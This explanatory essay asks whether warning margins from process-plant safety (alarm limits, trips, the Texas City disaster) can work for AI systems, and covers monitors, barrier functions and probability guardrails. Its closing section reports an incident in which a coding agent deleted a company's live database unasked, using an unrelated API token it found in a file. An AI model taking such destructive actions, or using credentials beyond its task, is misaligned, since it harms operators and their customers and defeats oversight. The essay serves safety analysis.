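# Do AI failures approach harm gradually enough for warning margins to work?

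## What do alarm and trip limits assume about how a failure unfolds?

A warning margin is the gap between the first alarm and the harm it is meant to prevent. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear reactors depend on such margins. Their engineers pick a quantity that indicates danger, such as the pressure in a vessel, and set a series of limits outside its normal range. Crossing the first limit sets off an alarm so that a person can respond. Crossing the next makes equipment shut the process down automatically, and beyond that something breaks. People or machines can stop an accident before then if the quantity crosses these limits in order and slowly enough for them to act.

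AI developers use measures similar to alarm and trip limits. They run monitors that flag or block what a system does, and several have named capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or stop. These measures work only if an AI failure passes through an earlier, visible state and stays there long enough for a response. Whether it does depends a good deal on the timescale. A model can write a harmful answer in seconds. An agent, an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions with tools, may go wrong over minutes or days. A training run can last for months, and so can the interval between one model and the next. Process engineers have spent decades learning when warning margins work and how they fail, so their terms and accidents are the place to begin.

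### Four pressures on one vessel

A pressure vessel might normally run at 10 bar, with an alarm that sounds at 12 bar, the alarm limit. At 14 bar, the trip limit, a sensor, a small computer and a valve act together to cut off whatever is feeding the pressure. At 18 bar the vessel may burst. These figures are invented, but the arrangement is standard. *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations* (Gould, 2025) gives the usual sequence: an ordinary control system that corrects small fluctuations, then alarms, then automatic trips, then relief valves. Each layer should act only when the one before it has failed to control the process. When the pressure leaves its normal range and moves towards a limit, engineers call this an excursion.

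Every layer uses up some of the time available before harm occurs. The total available is the process safety time, the interval between the failure that starts the excursion and the harmful event if the protective system does nothing. Gould takes this definition from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes the standard for automatic safety systems in process plants. The time used is the response time, the time needed to detect the problem, decide, act and have the action take effect. Roche and Summers write in *Are Your Safeguards Fast Enough to Be Effective?* that if a safeguard performs too slowly compared with the hazardous event, "it provides no protection at all".

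For a first estimate, Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, divide a distance by a speed:

time from alarm to harm = (value at harm − value at alarm) ÷ rate of change

They call the result process safety time too, although the official definition starts the clock earlier, at the failure itself. The difference matters, because the operator cannot use whatever time passes before the alarm sounds. "Warning margin" is the clearer name for the part that starts at the alarm. Suppose that the pressure in the example starts to climb from 10 bar at the moment of failure:

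| | at 0.2 bar a minute | at 4 bar a minute | at 40 bar a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal to alarm (10 to 12 bar) | 10 minutes | 30 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Alarm to trip (12 to 14 bar) | 10 minutes | 30 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Trip to damage (14 to 18 bar) | 20 minutes | 1 minute | 6 seconds |
| Process safety time | 40 minutes | 2 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Warning margin (alarm to damage) | 30 minutes | 90 seconds | 9 seconds |

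In the slow case, an operator has ten minutes to prevent a shutdown and half an hour to prevent a burst. If pressure in the same vessel rises at 4 bar a minute, with the same gauge and limits, the operator has 30 seconds before the trip and another minute before damage. The alarm still sounds, but it shouldn't be counted as protection because the operator has so little time to respond.

Akintoye and Harrow split a person's response to an alarm into detecting, understanding, deciding and acting. They cite a 2007 edition of the guidance from EEMUA, an engineering users' association, which recommends allowing at least 20 to 30 minutes for any alarm that a plant treats as a safety layer. Foord, in *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing*, notes that the 2013 edition sets no minimum, that the nuclear power industry uses 30 minutes, and that companies choose their own figures. By the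 formula, the alarm on the example vessel counts as a safety layer only if the pressure rises by no more than 6 bar in 20 minutes, or 0.3 bar a minute. With the nuclear industry's 30 minutes, the limit falls to 0.2 bar a minute, which the slow case only just meets.

Most of the twenty minutes for turning a valve is spent understanding the problem. At the time of the first Channel Tunnel fire, the written procedure for a fire alarm began with checking that the alarm was not false. According to Foord, that step contributed to a significant delay before the train driver heard about the fire.

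An alarm limit can be well below what the equipment can withstand and still leave little time to respond. Akintoye and Harrow analysed a distillation column in the design of a para-xylene plant, first with the formula and then with a simulation, because real rates of change are not constant. The column normally ran at 0.6 bar above atmospheric pressure, the limit they tested was 0.9, and the equipment could take 5.3. They modelled how the pressure would rise if the valve on the pipe that carries vapour off the top were shut. They also modelled the temperature at a compressor outlet after a loss of refrigerant to a condenser (62°C in normal running, a limit of 80, a maximum of 120), and the draining of liquid from the bottom of the column after the feed stopped. In all three cases the time was well below the 20 to 30 minutes, and they concluded that none of these alarms could serve as an effective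 safety layer.

Moving an alarm closer to normal operation gives the operator more time, but an alarm set inside the normal range goes off when nothing is wrong. Mahoney and Brooks, in *The Role of Process History in Reducing False Alarms*, therefore recommend setting it at the edge of that range. Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands, in *Getting the most from your safety alarms*, describe how operators lose confidence as the share of false alarms rises from zero towards half, and how their response falls towards zero.

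Moving the trip limit inwards also has a drawback, because it can shut the plant down needlessly. Mahoney and Brooks write that an automatic shutdown can mean anything from minutes of degraded running to hours or days offline, with extra risks in stopping and starting again. In 1996 the oil company Amoco reviewed 15 years of its refinery data and concluded that incidents were ten times more likely during start-ups than in normal operation. A needless trip therefore adds risk by forcing the plant through another start-up.

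### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The division gives a sensible answer only if there is something to measure and the measured quantity passes the alarm value before harm occurs. Its rate of change also needs an upper bound, the reading has to rise as the danger rises, and the plant has to be able to reach a safe state in the time left. Process plants are about as favourable a setting as there is, with physical quantities, known chemistry and decades of records, yet they break every one of these conditions.

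Mahoney and Brooks describe two cooling units that run side by side, each with a fan. Operators need to know when a fan has stopped, but nobody measures that directly, so the plant put alarms on the outlet temperatures, which also vary with the weather and the process. One unit's alarm was set just above the highest normal temperature, so a stopped fan did not trigger it on a cool day. The other's was set low enough to catch every stopped fan, but it also went off in normal running. No single temperature limit on either unit separates a stopped fan from normal running. Mahoney and Brooks say that engineers would have to redesign the alarm around the relation between readings, for instance the gap between the outlet temperature and the outside air.

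An alarm limit assumes that the measured quantity will cross it before reaching the point of harm. A pressure that climbs smoothly must pass 12 bar on its way to 18, but a quantity that moves in jumps can skip the alarm level unless the alarm is set at least one jump short of harm. Even when the quantity moves smoothly, setting the alarm requires knowing where harm begins. Akintoye and Harrow admit considerable uncertainty about that point and use the equipment's design limit instead. A system's design limit is that of its weakest part. The refinery steam system in Gould's case study had new alloy pipes with a design temperature of 480°C, but they joined older carbon steel with a design temperature of 280°C, according to PTQ (2025), the trade magazine that published the study. An engineer who looked only at the new pipes would have put the point of damage 200 degrees too high.

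Mahoney and Brooks say that calculating the rate of change for every fault would be ideal but is infeasible for most upsets, so engineers assume common or arbitrary rates for whole classes of variable. A bound on the speed of an excursion is therefore only as reliable as the list of faults engineers considered, and a fault they missed may well be faster than the bound.

Some excursions are too fast for any operator to stop. Foord describes a hazard study at a power station which found that cold fluid could make a pipe brittle enough to crack. In turbulent flow, the pipe wall follows the fluid's temperature within a few seconds. The station's protection was a low-temperature trip that closed a motor-driven valve, which took many minutes to shut. A nuclear criticality accident is faster still. It happens when enough fissile material, such as uranium or plutonium in solution, comes together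 in a shape that sustains a chain reaction. The first burst of radiation can be over in a fraction of a second. Plants fit criticality alarms, which cannot prevent the accident but can limit injuries, because workers are told to run at once and leaving even a few seconds sooner reduces their radiation dose.

Criticality also shows a problem that is separate from speed. Below a certain amount of material, each generation of neutrons is smaller than the last and the reaction dies away; slightly above it, the reaction grows. In its safety glossary, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls this sort of behaviour a cliff edge effect, in which a small change in one parameter abruptly moves a facility from one state to another that is severely abnormal. For example, a flood may rise against a sea wall for hours without affecting the plant behind it, but a few more centimetres of water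 can then submerge the emergency generators.

A slowly rising flood gives warning of generator failure only if someone measures the water and knows the height of the wall. Watching the generators alone does not help, because they do not get gradually worse as the water rises. A cliff edge therefore does not always rule out a warning, but the warning has to come from the parameter that is moving, and designers have to know where the edge is. If they don't, they can only leave a large margin. SGH's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024) lists adequate margins against cliff edges among the lessons of the Fukushima Daiichi accident, and the IAEA has written those lessons into its requirements for the design of nuclear power plants.

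A plant may be unable to reach a safe state even when the warning is good. The electric valve at Foord's power station would not have closed if a power failure had caused the low temperature. Foord also describes the 2009 accident at the Sayano–Shushenskaya hydroelectric station in Russia, where the gates that should have shut off the water to its ten turbines needed electricity to close. The power failed, the gates stayed open, and 75 people drowned. The accident that required the trip also cut the power the trip needed.

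That leaves the condition that the reading rises with the danger.

### Texas City, 23 March 2005

During a start-up at BP's refinery in Texas City, operators overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid escaped through the relief valves and a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which ignited. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal body that investigates industrial accidents, spent two years on the case. Its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) traces what happened in the tower almost minute by minute.

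The tower was 170 feet tall, but its level gauge covered only about 5 feet within the bottom 9, and no other working instrument measured the level above that. The written procedure called for filling the tower to halfway up the gauge. Crews habitually went higher, because the level tended to drop during a start-up and losing the flow out of the bottom could shut down the furnace. The high-level alarm, set at 72 per cent of the gauge's range, went off at 3:09 in the morning as the night shift filled the tower, and it stayed on until the explosion ten hours later. Because crews went past that level on purpose, the alarm did not distinguish a dangerous fill from a normal one. A second, independent alarm, set at about 78 per cent, failed to sound because its parts had worn and jammed.

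The day shift began pumping in more liquid at 9:51 with the outlet valve shut. CSB later worked out how much the tower really held:

| Time | Gauge reading | Level the reading implied | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The gauge's reading fell as the tower filled. The gauge measured the weight lost by a body hanging in the liquid and converted that loss into a level. The conversion was correct for only one liquid density, and technicians had set it for a liquid 0.8 times as dense as water. Nobody had updated the gauge's data sheet since 1975, when the tower was used for a different process. At the temperature at the bottom of the tower that afternoon, the liquid was about 0.55 times as dense as water. Once the liquid covered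 the body completely, a rising level no longer affected the reading, but the reading fell as the liquid grew hotter and less dense. CSB calculated that a fully submerged gauge at that temperature would show 78 per cent, which is what the operators saw on their screens.

This accident developed slowly. Between 11:16 and 1:04 the liquid rose 91 feet at a fairly steady rate of a little over 0.8 feet a minute. It reached the top of the tower and spilled over at 1:14. A working level sensor 67 feet up would have given nearly two hours' warning, about four times the nuclear industry's minimum warning time for an operator. Someone who considered only how gradual the failure was would have expected the alarms to work.

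The false reading was also believable. The board operator, who ran the unit from a central control room, expected the level to fall as the tower heated up, and he took the silence of the second alarm as confirmation. An outside worker could not check the level by eye because the sight glass had been too dirty to use for years. The flow readings could also have served as a check. They showed 20,000 barrels a day going into the tower and 4,100 coming out. The second number was wrong too, as almost nothing was coming out, but even the difference between the displayed figures meant that the tower was filling by nearly 16,000 barrels a day. The two figures appeared on separate screens, and the control system did not calculate the difference.

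By the time the danger was visible, the operators had little time left, and they spent it on the wrong problem. The first relief valve opened at 1:13:56. The pressure spike appeared on the control screens, and within 94 seconds of the valve opening the board operator had cut back the furnace fuel. He believed that gas had built up in the tower. Escaping liquid would have filled a drum downstream, and the drum's high-level alarm had not sounded. The float in that alarm had a hole in it. Technicians tested the alarm every six months by pushing the float up with a rod, and a float full of liquid passes that test.

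At 1:16, four minutes before the explosion, an alarm correctly went off in the sewer system that was taking some of the overflow. A little over two minutes later, liquid began to pour from the top of the stack. Somebody reported it by radio, and about 15 seconds after hearing this, two operators started to shut off the furnace fuel. The valve closed at 1:19:59. The cloud exploded at 1:20:04, most likely set off by an idling diesel truck about 25 feet from the drum, which nobody could have switched off from a control room. The feed to the tower was still running. No one had had time to sound the emergency alarm, and all of the dead were in or near office trailers close by.

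### What engineers do when time runs short

Suppose an engineer finds that an alarm on a vessel leaves the operator 90 seconds to respond. Plants usually estimate how often a hazard will occur, compare that with a target, and credit each safeguard with the risk it removes. Fialkowski and colleagues give the example of a hazard expected once in 10,000 years against a target of once in 100,000 years, which requires a tenfold reduction. Under international guidance, an operator's response to an alarm can be assumed to fail one time in ten, which would just meet the target. But the same guidance puts the chance of failure between 0.5 and 1 for a person under stress, and an operator with 90 seconds to respond to a rising gauge can fairly be described as under stress. The engineer therefore gives the alarm no credit. The plant may keep it, because it can still prevent a shutdown when a failure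 develops slowly, but the safety case must meet the target without it.

The next safeguard is an automatic trip, which removes the time needed to understand the problem and decide what to do. That was most of the twenty minutes, and only the hardware delays remain. PTQ gives typical closing times for shutdown valves of half a second to one second per inch of valve size with compressed air, and one to two seconds per inch with hydraulics. An 8-inch air-driven valve therefore closes in 4 to 8 seconds. At 4 bar a minute, the pressure rises about half a bar in that time and stops near 14.5 bar, well short of damage. At 40 bar a minute, there are only six seconds between trip and damage, but an 8-inch hydraulic valve takes 8 to 16 seconds to close, so the trip, like the alarm, acts too late.

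Even a fast trip can fail if its sensor is wrong. Texas City had no automatic shutdown on high level, and CSB lists several that could have helped, such as one that cuts off the feed. But a trip fed by the same gauge would not have fired, because that gauge's reading fell all morning. This is one reason for the rule, which Gould states, that the safety system must share no sensors, logic or valves with the ordinary controls. A trip needs far less time than a person does, but it still needs a quantity to measure, a reading that rises with the danger, and a safe state it can reach.

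Gould's steam system shows one way to reduce unnecessary trips. Simulation showed that the controls could recover from milder failures if the trip was delayed, but that severe failures needed immediate action. The engineers used two trip settings and a time delay to give the controls time to correct small excursions. The design relied on calculations of how fast each failure would develop, and copying it without them would be dangerous.

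Where even a trip is too slow, engineers try to make the event impossible. They give the example vessel walls thick enough for the highest pressure that any pump or reaction connected to it could produce. To prevent criticality, they use tanks so narrow that too many neutrons escape through the sides to sustain a chain reaction. CSB cites a ranking by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, that lists such passive safeguards as the most reliable, followed by active ones such as emergency shutdown systems, with written procedures last. The guidance quoted by Fialkowski and colleagues gives a failure probability of one in 10,000 or better for a vessel rated above its worst pressure, compared with one in ten for the operator and the alarm.

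Design of this kind needs no gauge, alarm or time to respond, but it does require someone to know how bad the worst case could be. A thick wall holds however fast the pressure rises, but it fails if the pressure goes higher than the designer thought possible or if corrosion has thinned it unnoticed. This kind of design is also not always possible, since a refinery cannot do without flammable liquids.

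Inherently safer design also costs money early. Foord says that companies often reject it because the capital saving is easy to see, while the lifetime cost of maintaining alarms and trips is hard to calculate. After the Texas City explosion, BP reviewed the 22 vent-stack systems of the type involved at its five US refineries, found that 17 handled flammable materials, and promised to remove those 17.

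## Can a system that acts in discrete steps have a warning margin at all?

As the liquid in the Texas City tower rose from 67 feet to 158, it had to pass through every height in between. A value in a computer program can jump straight to a very different one without passing an alarm limit on the way. In the 1980s two computer scientists used this difference to argue that people should not trust software the way they trust other machines. If the argument applies to AI, alarm limits may give no warning before a failure.

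### The objection from software engineering

Dijkstra (1988), in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, called the computer the first large-scale digital device. Most older devices, he wrote, respond in proportion, so pressing a pencil a little harder makes the line a little thicker. Often the response also moves in only one direction, so someone choosing a hammer can try it on the smallest and largest nails and trust it for every size between. But in a program, changing a single bit can have drastic consequences, and Dijkstra held that computing has "no meaningful metric in which 'small' changes and 'small' effects go hand in hand".

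Three years earlier David Parnas had resigned from a panel advising the US government on software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains the eight essays he submitted with his resignation. He argued that continuous functions describe analogue systems, which "can contain no hidden surprises". An engineer keeps each component inside its operating range, tests that it stays there, and relies on the mathematics for the rest. If a digital device has only a few states, the engineer can test them all. Software has far too many states to test and its functions are not continuous, so neither method works. Parnas also expected a missile defence battle to be so short that people would have little chance to intervene and none to correct the program.

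Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012) answered Parnas directly in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*. They showed that many everyday programs are continuous, and that some have the stronger property of Lipschitz continuity, which means that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. For example, if every number in a list changes by at most 1, the number at each position in the sorted list also changes by at most 1, even though the sorting program may take different branches. They concede that complete software systems are rarely continuous.

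In another of their examples, a program finds the shortest path through a network of N roads and reports the distance and the route. If the length of each road changes by up to a metre, the shortest distance changes by at most N metres, but the route may switch to entirely different roads. An engineer could therefore set an alarm on the distance, which changes gradually, but not on the route, which can jump.

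Continuity is a poor test of whether a system can have a warning margin, because it is easy to satisfy. Demillo and Lipton (1991), in *Defining software by continuous, smooth functions*, proved that for any program that moves between discrete states there is a smooth function that agrees with it on every legal state, just as you can draw a smooth curve through any row of dots. Foo (1993), in *Comments on "Defining software by continuous smooth functions"*, accepted the proof and reconciled it with a referee's objection that software is discontinuous in another sense, because small changes to the code can cause large changes in behaviour. Chaudhuri and his co-authors point out that a program computing the exponential function is continuous even though it greatly amplifies errors in its input. Parnas's claim that continuous systems have "no hidden surprises" is therefore too generous, as the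 physics of criticality had already shown.

### Where a neural network is smooth and where it jumps

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token, and then software picks one. Computing the scores is much closer to Dijkstra's pencil than to his programs. Jones (2026) notes in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* that the function from input to scores is smooth in a standard "dense" network. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, the function can jump where the routing changes.

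Smooth functions can still behave erratically when a system applies them repeatedly. Ordinary text generation feeds one chosen token back into the model. Jones instead fed back a blend of the likely next tokens and found that some settings led to repetition and others to chaos. He then reran loops in his smallest model, changing only how the computer grouped the requests, which alters rounding. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 repeating ones.

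The jump occurs when the model picks a token. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a minute change to the input can reverse their order. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, changed the inputs to two models in tiny steps. Most steps changed nothing, but a few abruptly shifted the model's internal representation. They also tested a fine grid of inputs around a point where the top two tokens were nearly tied, and between 15 and 16 per cent of neighbouring grid points had different top tokens. This is a worst case by construction, since the top token normally has a clear lead.

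Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that small rounding differences can change the text a language model writes. Researchers sent a Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the software always picking the top-scoring token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers varied because the load on the server affects how many requests it processes together, which changes the order in which it adds rounded numbers. When the researchers removed that dependence, all 1,000 answers matched.

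Both versions of the birthplace are true, so this jump did no damage, but other jumps can have larger effects. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, rounding differences in a reasoning model's early tokens can grow into different chains of thought and affect whether the answer is right.

The objection therefore applies to what an AI system writes or does, but much less to the calculations that produce its output. An agent choosing between archiving a folder and deleting it has no intermediate option. Its operator could watch the gap between the scores for the two options, which varies by degrees, but a narrow gap shows only that the choice is close. A model can also choose the harmful option when the gap is wide.

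These experiments, though, show how far apart separate runs can end up after a tiny difference in input or rounding. A warning margin concerns how far a single run can move towards harm in one step. A thermostat is a discrete device, either on or off, but a temperature alarm in the same room still works because the air takes time to warm.

### How far can one step go?

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, give the example of a shopping agent that must keep its user's bank balance above a month's living costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that the balance is $9,000 and the living costs are $3,000, so the balance starts $6,000 from harm. Let *a* be the distance from harm at which the alarm sounds, *J* the most one purchase can cost, and *n* the number of purchases the agent makes while a person responds.

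Just before the alarm sounds, the balance may be barely more than *a* above the floor. The next purchase sets off the alarm and can leave little more than *a* − J. During the response the agent makes *n* more purchases, which can use up another *n* × J. Something is certain to remain only if

*a* ≥ (*n* + 1) × J.

If an agent makes a purchase every 2 seconds and a person needs 10 minutes to stop it, the agent makes 300 purchases in that time, so the alarm must be at least 301 maximum-sized steps from harm. A trip that blocks the next action has *n* = 0, so it needs only *a* ≥ J, or one maximum-sized step. To give the operator a chance to act before a trip at that distance activates, the alarm must be one step further out, at 302.

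| Largest purchase | Time between purchases | Response | Distance the limit needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2 seconds | 10 minutes | $3,010 |
| $20 | 2 seconds | 10 minutes | $6,020 |
| $20 | 20 seconds | 10 minutes | $620 |
| $20 | 2 seconds | immediate trip | $20 |
| $6,000 | 2 seconds | immediate trip | $6,000 |

With a $20 cap and a purchase every 2 seconds, the alarm would have to go off at a balance of $9,020, which is more than the account holds. Slowing the agent to one purchase every 20 seconds solves the problem without changing the cap. The operator of an AI agent has an advantage here over a process engineer, who can seldom choose how fast pressure rises after a failure. A card limit enforced by the bank fixes J however the agent behaves, and a delay between actions reduces *n*.

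The condition is weaker than the one Dijkstra's pencil satisfies. The balance moves in jumps, and refunds can push it back up, but the derivation didn't assume that it changes continuously or in only one direction. Nested limits need a bound on the size of each step and an alarm that no step can take the system past unnoticed.

Those two requirements still rule out many real arrangements. If the monitor reads the balance only after every *m* purchases, the alarm can come up to *m* purchases late, and the condition becomes *a* ≥ (*n* + *m*) × J. With an hourly check, the agent with the $10 cap would need $21,000 of distance. Running copies of the agent in parallel also increases the required distance, because *n* counts every purchase from the shared account. Fifty copies would make 15,000 purchases during the response and need $150,010 of distance.

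In the last row of the table, a single purchase can use up the whole distance, so even a trip would have to be active from the starting balance onwards, which amounts to forbidding purchases. Deleting a company's only copy of a database or emailing a confidential file to a stranger can also do all the harm in one step. A limit that reacts to the state after each step cannot prevent this, wherever the engineer sets it. That leaves prevention by design, the last option in the process engineer's order of alarm, trip and prevention. The engineer can remove the system's ability to perform the action, or add a pre-execution check that tests each proposed action before it takes effect.

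### Letting the steps shrink near the edge

Control engineers, who design the steering of robots and aircraft, often use a rule in which the permitted step gets smaller as the limit gets closer. They define a function h that gives every state of the system a number. The number is positive or zero in the set of states they want the system to stay in, and negative outside it. For the shopping agent, h is the balance minus $3,000. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the condition for a system that moves in steps:

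h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now), where γ is greater than 0 and at most 1.

The constant γ (gamma) is the largest share of the remaining distance that one step may use up. If h starts at zero or above and every action meets the condition, h never becomes negative, because each step leaves at least 1 − γ of the previous value. A smaller γ keeps the system further from the edge, and with γ = 1 the rule only forbids crossing it.

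Suppose γ is 0.01 for the shopping agent. The first purchase can cost at most $60. If the agent always spends as much as the rule permits, the second can cost at most $59.40, and after 300 purchases it still has 4.9 per cent of its original distance, about $294. A person who needs ten minutes to arrive will therefore be in time, wherever the alarm is set. *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions* (2019) proves that a function of this general type exists if and only if the system stays inside its safe set. Every system that stays safe therefore has such a function, but the theorem does not help in finding it.

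To apply the rule, the controller needs a model that predicts h(next) before it acts. For a purchase, the prediction is simple subtraction, but nobody has an equation for how far an email to an angry customer moves a company towards a lawsuit. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, find that classical methods suit systems with few variables and known equations, and recommend machine-learned approximations for systems with many variables. Their running example, a car on a race track, has five variables (two for position, plus heading, speed and rate of turn). Pandya and colleagues built a similar safeguard for a language model that steers a simulated car from written descriptions. Its input is an array of nearly 379,000 numbers (370 by 1,024).

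The rule also assumes that some available action meets the condition in every state where h is at or above zero. This requires more than the system being safe at the moment. In the tutorial by Wang and colleagues, the car has a top speed of 1.5 metres a second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs about 1.1 metres to slow from top speed to its minimum speed. If it is heading straight for the edge at top speed from half a metre away, it is still on the track, but neither braking nor turning will keep it there. An h that measured only the distance to the edge would rate this state as safe. A valid h has to be below zero there, so the limit it sets lies well inside the edge of the track, just as an operator's alarm has to be set well below the bursting pressure.

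Engineers turn such a function into a safety filter, which Wang and colleagues divide into a monitor that checks each proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and a rule for when the fallback takes over. Most safeguards on language models have only the monitor, and the system refuses to act when the monitor rejects an action. Pandya and colleagues point out that refusing is not always safe, since a driving agent that refuses to steer will hit whatever is in front of it. A shopping agent can stop at any moment without doing further harm, but an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system may have no safe way to stop.

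### Can the probability of harm serve as the gauge?

Many actions have no measurable distance to harm. For example, an email either leaks a secret or does not. One option is to monitor the probability of harm, which can take any value between 0 and 1 even when the harm is all or nothing.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) shows how a guardrail could put an upper bound on the probability that an AI system's proposed action will cause harm. This is difficult because several theories of how the world works may fit the evidence but predict different outcomes for the action. The method searches the plausible theories for one that predicts a high probability of harm, and the guardrail rejects the action if that probability is above a set limit. The results are theoretical, and the paper leaves building a practical guardrail as an open problem.

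This gives a graded number for each action, but the number need not change gradually from one action to the next. An agent's current action may carry a risk of one in a billion and its next a risk of one in two. No J limits the change, so an alarm on the current action gives little warning about the next. The bound therefore belongs in a check before each action is executed, and the limit has to be strict because small risks add up. At one in a million per action, 100 million actions could produce 100 harmful events on average. To keep the chance of any harmful event below 1 per cent over those actions, the limit would have to be one in 10 billion.

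Developers more often estimate a model's probability of failure by testing it many times and counting the failures. If a model fails once in a million uses, 100,000 tests have about a 9.5 per cent chance of producing even one failure, but 100 million uses after release will produce about 100. The developer will therefore most likely see no failures in testing and many in service, although the model has not changed.

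A clean test record limits how high the failure rate can be, but only loosely. Zero failures in 100,000 independent tests rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one in 33,000, and a system failing at that rate would still fail some 3,000 times in 100 million uses. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, from which one may conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That conclusion is weak, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without a failure.

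Skalse and colleagues stress that the inference holds only while conditions stay the same. Human drivers, for example, might drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them. With language models, conditions can change faster, and users can change them deliberately. Skalse and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

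For frequent, minor harms, a failure rate can still give a warning. If a customer-service model wrongly refuses one refund in 10,000 and the rate climbs to three in 10,000, a company handling a million requests a week will notice and can intervene before most of the potential damage is done. The rate can't give this warning of a catastrophe, because the first failure counted is the catastrophe itself. Until then the count is zero, whether the true rate is zero or one in 100 million. At one in 100 million, 100 million uses have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one catastrophe, while 100,000 tests have a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing one.

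To warn of a first catastrophe, a gauge has to measure something observable that comes before the harm. Erik Jones and colleagues (2025) propose such a measure in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test request, they estimate the probability that the model would produce a given dangerous response, even if it never does so in testing. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but a few are larger, and the largest grows predictably as the number of requests increases. They can therefore use a modest test set to forecast how risky the worst request will be among far more requests, and their forecasts held up for increases of up to a thousandfold.

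The forecast provides a warning margin of a sort, because a developer could see it cross a limit before release and hold the model back. It covers much less than a pressure gauge does. Somebody must name the dangerous response in advance, and the test requests must resemble those that users will send. The forecast can show that the present model will probably produce a dangerous answer over a billion requests, but not that an answer it is writing is about to become dangerous.

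### Proof in place of a margin

Skalse and colleagues conclude from the limits of testing that high-stakes AI needs "guaranteed safe AI", a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain about them. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. They compare AI today with civil engineering in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within a decade. Better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent.

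The check in this framework happens before harm begins to develop, like a process engineer's calculation of how thick a vessel's wall must be. It needs no alarm distance or response time, and it makes no difference how far a single action moves the system towards disaster, provided the proof covers that action. Barrier functions apply a similar idea on a smaller scale, with the predictive model as the world model and the safe set as the specification.

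The check instead needs a world model that is right about everything the proof depends on, and a specification that leaves out no serious harm. A proof that an agent never sends a file outside the company gives little assurance if the model of the company's network omits a shared folder that outsiders can read. The proof would still be valid, and as with the Texas City level gauge, nobody would have reason to doubt it.

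Parnas was sceptical of this route too. In one of his eight essays, he argues that mathematical proofs of correctness could not make the missile shield's software reliable. Elsewhere in the collection, he judges that the logical expressions describing real programs are too complex for people or the computers of 1985 to handle. Computers have improved, but another of his arguments does not depend on computing power. Software that aims weapons relies on assumptions about the enemy's missiles, and the enemy can change those missiles on the day of the battle. Any world model that includes people who want the system to fail has the same weakness.

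## Is there any warning before a single harmful output or action?

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and vehicle records for car rental firms. The agent sent one request to Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, and PocketOS says the deletion took nine seconds. An alarm on the state of the database could not have helped, because the harm happened in a single step. A warning could only have come from the agent's earlier steps, the model's internals, a check on the request, or a delay before the request took effect.

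### What came before the call

Most of the public record comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. He wrote it the next day, while his customers were missing three months of bookings. The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it hit a mismatch in its login credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway.

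To do that, the agent needed an API token, a password that lets a program send commands to Railway. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web addresses, and Crane says the company did not know it could also delete storage. The volume held the live database.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's account, which confirms the parts that Railway could see.

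| Step in the run | Who reports it | What an observer could have seen |
|---|---|---|
| The credentials do not match | Crane | An error message |
| The agent searches for a token | Crane | File reads outside the task |
| The agent takes a token from the user's machine | Crane and Abdelwahab | A stored password entering the agent's working text |
| The agent asks Railway to delete a named volume | Crane and Abdelwahab | The full text of the command |

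So there were precursors, and a program watching the agent's file reads could have raised an alarm while the agent was searching for a token, before it sent any delete request. It is unclear whether a person could have acted on that alarm, since neither account gives the time of each step. The search was also a weak signal, because coding agents read files all the time and, as Abdelwahab notes, customers' deployment scripts send Railway the same kind of authenticated request.

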